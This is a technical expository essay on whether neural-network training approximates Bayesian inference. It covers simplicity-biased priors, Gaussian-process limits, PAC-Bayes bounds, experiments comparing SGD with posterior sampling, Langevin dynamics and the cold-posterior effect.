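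Mingard and colleagues estimate that the σ_w = 8 prior still makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This doesn't make a random draw likely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two exponentials cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions with K = 100 are together about a million times as likely as those with K = 0. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1 and a heavy concentration on complex functions at σ_w = 8.

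A modest change in the exponent can separate a network that generalizes from one that doesn't, so knowing only that a network has a simplicity bias is not enough to predict whether it will generalize.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports similar patterns with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Larger initial weights and more layers both worsened generalization in tanh networks. Depth can also have the opposite effect. An appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint reports a proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks on binary inputs, adding layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same output.

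### Infinitely wide networks have a prior we can write down

For very wide networks, sampling is unnecessary. Each neuron adds up a huge number of small random contributions from the layer before, so its value is approximately Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs on any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution with density proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y).

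Here y lists the outputs before any threshold, and K is now the matrix of covariances between the outputs for each pair of inputs. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*, and the rule that gives the covariances is its *kernel*. The architecture and the variances of the weights and biases fully determine the kernel, which has an explicit formula for fully connected ReLU networks.

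The threshold neuron already works this way, because b and w + b are jointly Gaussian with a correlation ρ of about 0.71. Two such quantities have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 3/4 here and matches the combined probability of the two constant functions.

The kernel also explains the chaotic regime. The preprint shows that in an infinitely wide tanh network, the correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs goes to zero as the depth and the spread of the weights go to infinity. Every labelling of m inputs then has probability 2^−m. This prior is known exactly, but because it is uniform, the labels of some inputs give no information about the labels of others. With small enough weights and many layers, the correlations go to one instead, and the network gives every input the same output.

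Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues tested how well a Gaussian process approximates them. They drew 10^7 random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons and recorded how it labelled ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labellings closely matched those from the corresponding Gaussian process. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings. For larger sets, the Gaussian process's own probabilities have to be approximated, because there is no general formula for the probability of a whole list of yes-or-no labels.

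Once we have this prior, we can put it into a theorem. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a learner on new examples drawn from the same source as its training data. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights reproduce all m training labels. If the learner picks functions according to the Bayesian posterior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error ε satisfies

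−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

This bound requires much less of the prior than the imitator or the harm guardrail in the previous section. Nobody has to list hypotheses or bound the weight of the true one, because the prior enters only through P(S). For 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had an error of 2.3% and a bound of 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a P(S) of about 2^−2,000, far larger than the 2^−10,000 of a uniform prior. For CIFAR-10, the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, which is barely better than guessing.

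The bound depends on whether SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that the posterior assigns them, which the next section covers. It also depends on the assumed spread of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the spread they measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%. The formula for the prior is exact in the limit, but researchers still have to choose its parameters.

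In the infinite-width limit, the features that the hidden layers extract from the input stay fixed during training, whereas in finite networks they change. Mingard and colleagues expect this change, called feature learning, to be an important reason neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

### What the measurements leave open

Different measures of complexity can disagree. The string 101010… has equal numbers of ones and zeros, so its entropy is as high as possible, but its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low. Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures and found that they were correlated and gave similar plots against probability. This supports the general pattern, but a theorem needs the weights of particular functions, and the measures can differ on those.

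In larger models, even the general pattern can depend on the measure. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied trained CLIP models, which match images with text. They made the neurons' response smoother in steps, which should favour simpler functions. For one model, an existing measure based on how much the output varies between two images stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. Their own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They conclude that theirs is more informative. They may be right, but they assume that smoothing strengthens the bias, which is part of what a measure should be used to establish.

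Performance also depends on architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to find the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. The transformers coped better than the perceptrons with noisy labels but struggled with longer parities. The perceptrons handled longer parities better and improved steadily with more data.

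This is not a direct comparison of two priors. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularization. With large datasets, the transformers often failed to fit even their training data in the time allowed, so part of the difference comes from how fast the networks learn. Paren still gives good reason not to assume that a prior measured on a perceptron applies to a transformer.

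The largest gap is between seven binary inputs and the inputs of a modern model. For bigger networks, researchers have to restrict the inputs and can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 sets of weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 2^1,000 possible two-class labellings. More probable labellings were again simpler, but this trend among the sampled functions gives little evidence about any function that wasn't sampled. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias at initialization.

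### Does simplicity justify the prior?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that showing that networks favour simple functions is not enough to explain why they generalize well. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect good generalization to the simplicity of a *class* of functions, meaning that the class is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects that property to generalization, and using the word "simplicity" for both properties makes the gap easy to miss.

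The preprint accepts much of this. It points out that the well-known 1987 "Occam's Razor" theorem depends on how many functions are in the class, so a small class of very complicated functions would get the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The PAC-Bayes bound likewise holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the training data, including one that favours complicated functions. Its strength depends on the prior probability of the training labels, so a prior that favours simple functions helps only if the labels come from a simple rule.

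The preprint's reply is that a simplicity bias helps a great deal if there is reason to think the target is even moderately simpler than most functions. The vast majority of functions have nearly the highest possible complexity, so this assumption rules out almost all of them. The bias makes performance slightly worse on the huge number of complex targets, and averaged over all possible target functions it gives no advantage, as the no-free-lunch theorems show.

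Whether real targets are simple is then an empirical question. The preprint cites estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35. These estimates show that the images are highly structured, but not that the correct labelling is simple in the particular sense that a given network favours.

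Even when the correct rule is fairly simple, a network may favour a simpler one that is wrong. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner that minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose the task is to classify digits by shape, but colour usually predicts the right answer in the training images. If the shape rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves 0.1 bits of correction per image, the learner uses colour until it has seen 9,000 images. Marty and colleagues found that trained networks switched between such rules in the order this account predicts. They also note that the length of a rule's description depends on what is built into the learner. A rule can therefore be simple for one network and complex for another, so evidence that a network's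 simplicity bias suits some kind of data has to concern that particular network.

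## Comparing the functions that training finds with the Bayesian posterior

The PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section applies to a learner that samples functions from the Bayesian posterior. Such a learner can draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits every training example, then keep that network. SGD instead draws random weights once and adjusts them. Its design does not guarantee that it finds each function with about the same probability as repeated drawing does, so researchers have had to compare the two by experiment.

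### One neuron, trained two ways

The threshold neuron from the previous section is small enough for us to work out both answers by hand. Its two weights, w and b, start as independent standard Gaussian draws, and the only training example has output 1 for input 0. The posterior gives probability 3/4 to the function that always outputs 1 and 1/4 to negation.

Now suppose we train the neuron by gradient descent in very small steps. We use log loss, treat wx + b as the log odds of output 1, and stop as soon as the neuron fits the example. Since the input is 0, w doesn't affect the loss, so training changes only b. Half of the runs start with b above zero and stop at once. Of these, 3/4 return "always 1", as in the posterior. In the other half, b rises until it is just above zero, while w is still as likely to be negative as positive, so only 1/2 of these runs return "always 1". Overall, training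 returns "always 1" with probability 5/8, compared with 3/4 under the posterior.

If we keep training past that point, b keeps growing, because a larger b always lowers the log loss. The probability of "always 1" then approaches one. The posterior stays at 3/4, because it depends only on the initial distribution and on whether the function fits the data.

### A million training runs on handwritten digits

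In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis compared the two distributions on real images. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and learned to sort MNIST digits into even and odd. They used 10,000 training images and treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions that fit the training data.

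A million training runs were used to estimate how often SGD finds each function. Each run started from fresh initial weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. The network's labels for the test images were then recorded to identify the function it had found. The share of runs that ended at a function estimates the probability that SGD finds it.

Drawing random weights until the network fits 10,000 labels would take far too long, so for the Bayesian side of the comparison they used the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. With squared-error loss, this process has a posterior with an exact formula, and they drew a million sets of test labels from that posterior.

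SGD and the Gaussian process both found 913 of the functions, which account for 97.70% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The same few tens of functions make up 90% of each distribution. The two probabilities of a common function typically agree to within a factor of ten, whereas the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^−30. Over all runs, the mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

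Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three or fewer errors on the test images, so both procedures must strongly favour accurate functions to find them. Since the Gaussian process involves no SGD, Mingard and his co-authors conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training.

The 913 functions are not independent confirmations, however, because in both distributions the probability of misclassifying several test images together is close to the product of the probabilities for each image. If each of the 100 images is about as likely to be misclassified under SGD as under the Gaussian process, then most functions will also have similar probabilities under both. The agreement is still substantial, but it amounts to a match between about a hundred per-image probabilities.

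### Where the match weakens

Mingard and his co-authors found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The match also became closer as they increased the number of MNIST training images from 1,000 to 20,000.

The training settings still affected which functions the networks learned. With Adam and log loss, the mean test error on MNIST was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave lower errors. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* describes such differences as second-order effects. They are small compared with the gap between a trained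 network and guessing, but an error rate that more than doubles would matter in most applications. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it cannot predict this change.

SGD was closer to the Bayesian posterior than to the neural tangent kernel, which describes an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Ten million samples from the kernel missed functions that accounted for about 34% of the SGD probability.

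The optimizer and the Gaussian process disagreed most clearly when Mingard and his co-authors replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and used 50 test images. The mean test error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's.

Their explanation compares two regions of weight space for each function. One contains the weights that compute the function, and its volume determines the function's posterior probability. The other is the *basin of attraction*, which contains the starting points from which training ends at that function. Functions whose volumes are many orders of magnitude larger than others can reasonably be expected to have larger basins too. Random labels reduce the differences in volume, so the details of the optimizer have more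 influence. On this account, SGD should resemble the posterior only when some functions have much higher posterior probability than others. Real datasets often contain wrong labels, so the failure on random labels also matters in practice.

The experiment also could not go much beyond 100 test images, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed. All the tasks had two classes, and all the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. The Gaussian process is also only a stand-in for the finite network's posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that it closely matched random finite networks on ten images, but that tested the prior, not the posterior after 10,000 training images.

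### Skalse's argument that networks are "kind of Bayesian"

Skalse has argued from these results that neural networks are "kind of Bayesian". A network with many more weights than it needs can fit its training data in a vast number of ways. If training selects among these roughly in proportion to their initial probability, it has the same effect as taking the initial distribution as a prior and updating on the function fitting the data. Generalization would then come mainly from the parameter-function map, with SGD making only a small difference. Skalse explains the map's bias towards simple functions with an informal version of the compression argument from the previous section.

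Other researchers accepted random sampling as a good first approximation but were unsure how much the remaining differences mattered. One suggested that these differences might grow with more gradient descent. The neuron above is an example, since further training moves it away from the posterior once b is well above zero.

Another objection concerns simplicity. The measurements use functions on a finite list of inputs, but most real inputs vary continuously, and the distances between them matter. A preference for smooth functions would help a network interpolate between training points without giving it a general preference for short programs. Skalse replied that most complexity measures roughly agree about which objects are complex, and that sampling requires a finite list. His critics answered that the measures might not agree once the distances between inputs are discarded. The critics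 seem right to me about the evidence, but their point doesn't affect the comparison between SGD and the posterior, which involves no complexity measure.

Skalse himself points out that the prior is not universal. A program that copies its input to its output is very short, but a fully connected network has trouble learning to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on odd numbers, whose last digit is always 1, it will not reliably copy even numbers. So even if training did sample from the posterior, a theorem that assumes a universal prior would not apply.

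### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test uses finite networks and no Gaussian process. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume (the *volume hypothesis*). They tested this with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. This procedure samples exactly from the posterior described at the start of this section. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD.

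The volume hypothesis is weaker than the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. It concerns the accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data, and two procedures can have the same average accuracy while making different mistakes.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the reported similarity to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, mean test accuracy was 83.6% with SGD and 82.8% with guessing. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, accuracy was 96.3% with SGD and about the same as before with guessing.

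The change of scale greatly affected what SGD found because large weights produce large outputs. Once a network with large weights classifies the training images correctly, its log loss is already close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops. The change didn't affect guessing or the prior over functions, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive constant doesn't change which class the network chooses.

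Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data. Further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, so SGD moved towards functions that random sampling rarely found.

They then varied network size. Wider networks generalized better under SGD, but guessing did about equally well at every width, and the probability that a guess fitted the data also stayed constant. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessing less accurate and made SGD either less accurate or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

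The experiments used very small training sets, with at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, because guessing takes too much computation on larger ones. A rule that labels images at random has about one chance in four billion of matching 32 two-class labels.

### Counting weight settings with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) contrast these results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used much larger training sets. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the volume with low training loss had test performance similar to or better than that of networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

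Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and hence 2^75,958 possible settings, which is far too many to list. They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start from some setting of the weights, and give every combination of training and test accuracy the same estimated count.
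2. Propose flipping a few weights. Always accept the move if the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the current count to the new one.
3. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now is, which makes a return to it less likely.
4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, repeat with smaller increases until the estimates settle.

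The more common a combination is, the higher its estimate becomes, so the final estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracies in percent for ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (the pictures of clothing). The first number in each cell is the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images. The second is the mean accuracy after minibatch training with Adam, which Pakman and colleagues label SGD.

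| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

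SGD's advantage falls from between 17 and 27 percentage points with 30 images to between 7 and 12 points with 600. Most of the fall happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the advantage falls in three cases and rises in the other three by about a point or less, well within the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

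This partly reconciles the earlier results, but a gap in accuracy tends to shrink anyway as both methods improve. With 30 images, a typical fitting network makes 1.3 to 1.6 times as many errors as one trained with SGD, and with 600 it makes 1.2 to 1.8 times as many. The ratio falls in four of the six cases and rises in two, including from 1.6 to 1.8 for the wider MNIST network. These ratios give no clear sign that random sampling will catch up with SGD.

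Training on the whole dataset at each step did better than minibatch training in every MNIST case and about equally well on Fashion-MNIST with 600 images, so the noise from small batches doesn't explain training's advantage over random sampling. Random sampling did better with the wider network in five of six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's results. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets. They also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

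### When every fitting network is right

With enough training data, the choice among networks that fit the data can stop mattering. In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) consider a network with d weights that can compute the true function exactly. Let d* be the dimension of the set of weight settings that do so. They prove that after d − d* + 1 training examples, a randomly sampled network that fits the data computes the true function with probability one.

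A straight line y = wx + b has two weights and only one correct setting of them, so d = 2 and d* = 0. The theorem's threshold is then three examples, although two are enough to determine the line. In a large network, many weight settings can compute the same function, so d* can be large and the threshold can be much smaller than the number of weights.

The sampling distribution can be any density over the fitting weights, so the prior has no influence beyond the threshold. This conclusion depends on exact, noise-free numerical outputs, a true function that the network can represent, and smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU. A class label contains much less information than an exact number, so the theorem doesn't predict how many images the experiments above would need.

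### Volume within and between basins

Training could sample exact weights differently from the posterior and still match it at a coarser level. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose argue that optimizers do not sample by volume within a basin but may do so between basins.

Their argument uses a bowl-shaped loss that is steeper in some directions than in others, such as ½(x² + 10y²). Gradient descent in very small steps for time t multiplies x by e^(−t) and y by e^(−10t). If both weights start with standard deviation 1, their spreads at t = 1 are 0.37 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 8,100. If we treat the loss as a negative log-likelihood, the posterior's spreads are 0.71 and 0.30, a ratio of only 2.3. Gradient descent therefore concentrates the weights far too much in the steep direction. Adding noise of equal strength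 in all directions would correct this in the long run, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore think the strong version of the volume hypothesis, that training samples from the exact posterior, is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training ends in a low-loss region with probability proportional to the initial probability of the whole basin that leads there. This would be enough for many purposes if all the networks in one basin behaved alike.

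To test the general idea, they trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways, one of which rewarded it for doing badly on a held-out set of images. This "poisoned" network generalized worse than the other, and the region of similar networks around it had a smaller estimated volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the estimates are lower bounds of unknown accuracy, and the experiment didn't measure how often ordinary training would reach either region.

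### Whether training forgets its initial weights

If training sampled from the posterior, changing the initial weights without changing the prior over functions would not affect the results. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the scale of a nine-layer convolutional network's initial weights by up to 25 before training it on CIFAR-10. The network uses batch normalization, which rescales its internal values to a standard size, so the larger scale should barely affect the function that the initial weights compute.

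With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed this gap. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales. With a well-tuned SGD recipe that included a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, accuracy reached 94.2% and didn't vary measurably across scales.

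Das and colleagues explain this by how much regularization accumulates during training. For SGD without a penalty on the weights, they propose measuring it as the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 multiplies this measure by about 17, whereas raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100. The tenfold increase cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but only from 26.5 to 23.8 points with batches of 128. Adding a suitable penalty on large weights reduced the spread to 0.3 points for both batch sizes.

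The low-learning-rate result clearly departs from posterior sampling. The well-tuned result is compatible with it, but would also occur if training replaced the initial bias with a new one. Das and colleagues describe a network's bias in practice as the architecture's prior filtered by training. One would therefore have to check the posterior against the particular training recipe before using it as a model of training, and fitting the training data is not a sufficient check.

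### Using the posterior as a stand-in for training

Where the functions that training finds closely match the posterior, we can draw conclusions about average performance. The PAC-Bayes bound gives a reasonable estimate of test error, and the posterior shows which mistakes will be common. Networks trained from different random starts could also serve as approximate samples from the posterior, so averaging their predictions would approximate the Bayesian mixture.

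A single training run gives one sample, not the mixture. In the coin example from the first section, the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.65 after two heads. A learner that samples one coin from the posterior predicts 0.8 about 54% of the time, 0.5 about 42% of the time and 0.2 about 3% of the time. The loss bound for the mixture doesn't apply to this learner.

The match is also weak evidence about rare outcomes. Suppose SGD found each of the 913 shared functions with at most ten times its Bayesian probability. The SGD probability of any kind of outcome would then be at most ten times its posterior probability, plus 2.3 percentage points for the runs that ended at other functions. If the posterior probability of getting a harmful function were one in a million, this bound would show only that SGD finds one less than about 2.3% of the time. A million runs would also usually miss a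 function that comes up once in ten million.

Even a perfect match with the Bayesian posterior on the 100 test images would not show how the networks behave on other inputs, because two networks count as the same function in this experiment whenever they agree on those images. It also would not establish the lower bound on the prior weight of the truth that the cautious imitator and the harm guardrail need.

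## Treating the weights themselves as a Bayesian posterior

The previous section compared functions, but some researchers have explored a stronger claim about the weights themselves. SGD estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. On this view, if training runs for long enough, the noise makes SGD visit each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. A trained network would then be a sample from a posterior that researchers can write down, because it depends only on the training data, the architecture and a prior over weights.

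### How noise turns descent into sampling

Let U(w) be the negative log of the prior times the likelihood at weights w, so that the posterior density is proportional to exp(−U(w)). With a Gaussian prior, U is the total log loss on the training data plus a penalty on large weights, which many engineers already add in ordinary training.

Gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of U until they reach a minimum. The *Langevin equation*, which physicists use for a particle in a fluid, adds a random push at every moment:

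dw/dt = −dU/dw + η(t).

Here η(t) is Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction, with variance 2T per unit of time. T is the *temperature*. The slope pulls the weights towards the minimum while the noise scatters them, and in the long run their probability density settles at

p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T).

This is the *stationary distribution*, and at T = 1 it is the posterior. For a single weight with U = ½aw², the variance settles at T/a, so it doubles when the temperature doubles.

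The link to SGD comes from Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. For learning rate r, N training examples and batches of B examples, they found that the noise in SGD has a scale of about rN/B. Suppose that the gradients of individual examples vary equally in all directions, with the same variance σ² throughout weight space. SGD would then follow the Langevin equation at temperature

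T = rNσ²/(2B).

Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the temperature, and only one ratio of the two gives T = 1.

Smith and Le tested a consequence of this with a small network and 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the ratio r/B matters, but much weaker evidence for posterior sampling, since the effect of almost any shape of noise could depend on the same ratio. These networks also had no penalty on large weights, so U contained no prior. When Smith and Le added a penalty, small batches lost much of their advantage over training on all the data at once.

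The Langevin argument also replaces the prior used in the last two sections, the distribution of initial weights, with whatever penalty the engineer puts in the loss. The initial weights no longer matter because a stationary distribution doesn't depend on where the process started.

### Matching the posterior around one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how well SGD with a constant learning rate can match a posterior. They made four assumptions:

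1. The noise in the gradients is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance is constant over the region that the weights visit.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous equation to describe them.
4. The weights stay near a minimum where the loss is a quadratic bowl.

The stationary distribution is then Gaussian. In the simplest case, along a direction where the average loss has curvature a and the gradients of individual examples have variance c, the weights have variance rc/(2Ba) under SGD and 1/(Na) under the posterior. A single learning rate can make the two variances equal in every direction only if c is the same in every direction. Otherwise, Mandt and colleagues show that the learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence between the stationary distribution and the posterior is 2B/N divided by the average of c over all the weights.

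That compromise can be poor. Suppose a network has two weights, with curvatures 1 and 100, and the gradient noise is also 100 times as strong in the steep direction. At the best learning rate, SGD gives both weights a variance of about 0.02/N. The posterior variances are 1/N and 0.01/N, so SGD's variance is 50 times too small in the flat direction and two times too large in the steep one.

Multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance removes the mismatch. Mandt and colleagues proved that, under the four assumptions, SGD then samples from the exact posterior. They also found close matches in linear and logistic regression. But for a network with n weights, this matrix has n² entries, which makes it impractical for large networks.

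Ordinary training breaks the assumptions in several ways. Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which shrinks the noise in the updates before the weights can settle into a stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues concede that early training often violates all four assumptions and that it is hard to say anything general about that phase. The assumptions also require noise and curvature in every direction. Gradient noise from N examples spans fewer than N independent directions, so a network with more weights than examples has no noise in some directions. The noise also almost vanishes, along with the gradients, once a network fits every example with high confidence.

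Even where the assumptions hold, they describe a single minimum. The time the process needs to escape that minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, so a run of realistic length will not visit distant minima in proportion to their posterior probability. This fits Das and colleagues' finding that long training at a low learning rate does not erase the effect of the scale of the initial weights.

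### Posteriors that predict better when cooled

Other researchers have sampled the weight posterior directly and compared its predictions with those of SGD. This comparison helps test the claim that SGD runs are samples from the posterior. The log loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their separate log losses, so if the claim were true, the posterior average would predict at least as well as an SGD run does on average.

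Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that averaging predictions over samples from the Bayes posterior (T = 1) gave worse results than a single network trained with SGD. They drew the samples by simulating a version of the Langevin equation with momentum, using small batches and added noise. They found this with a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged over 27 snapshots, and with a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews.

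Lowering the temperature fixed this. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and log loss improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the average at T = 0.0001 was still better than a single SGD network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Distributions with T < 1 are called *cold posteriors*. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. In the coin example from the first section, it would raise the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin after two heads from 54% to 92%, and the predicted probability of a third head from 0.65 to 0.78. Bayes' rule does not justify that extra confidence, so a cold posterior that predicts better suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

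Wenzel and colleagues looked for the fault in all three. Their sampler passed its accuracy checks, and on small networks with artificial data it agreed with a more exact method. Neither changing the batch size nor extrapolating to an infinite number of snapshots removed the effect. They suspected the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 for every weight. Networks drawn from it put most CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, much as the threshold neuron favours constant functions. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect either.

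### Sixty million epochs of sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs far more computation. To produce each sample, the sampler gives the weights a random momentum and simulates their motion over the landscape of U for many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Every step uses the gradient on the whole training set, so there is no batch noise.

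On CIFAR-10, drawing one sample took 70,248 steps. Three separate runs on 512 specialized processors used as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The networks closely resembled those in the earlier study, but the two studies differed in other parts of their design.

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Small batches | Whole training set |
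| Networks averaged, CIFAR-10 | 27 | 720 |
| Networks averaged, film reviews | 7 | 1,200 |
| Prior variance, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Prior variance, film reviews | 1 | 1/40 |
| Altered copies of training images | Yes | No |
| Posterior at T = 1 against one SGD network | Worse | Better |

At T = 1, the posterior average beat both single SGD networks and averages of 50 of them on accuracy and log loss. On the film reviews, no other temperature that Izmailov and colleagues tried did better on either measure. The form of the prior made little difference there, with accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% for three families of prior. They conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the prior over weights does.

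It is still uncertain how close these samples are to the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between runs with the variation within each run. The runs agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights varied over quite different ranges from run to run. The predictions are therefore more trustworthy than the sampled weights.

The posterior also did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and other distortions to the CIFAR-10 test set, the posterior average was less robust than averages of SGD networks, and under heavy corruption it was less accurate than even a single SGD network. If its log loss was also higher, then by the inequality above SGD networks are not samples from this posterior, even though the posterior predicts better on ordinary test images. Cooling the posterior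 made it considerably more robust.

### What became of the cold posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to data augmentation, here training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they ran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Augmentation gives a network more information than the N original images contain, but the likelihood is still weighted for only N images, so some cooling is arguably reasonable.

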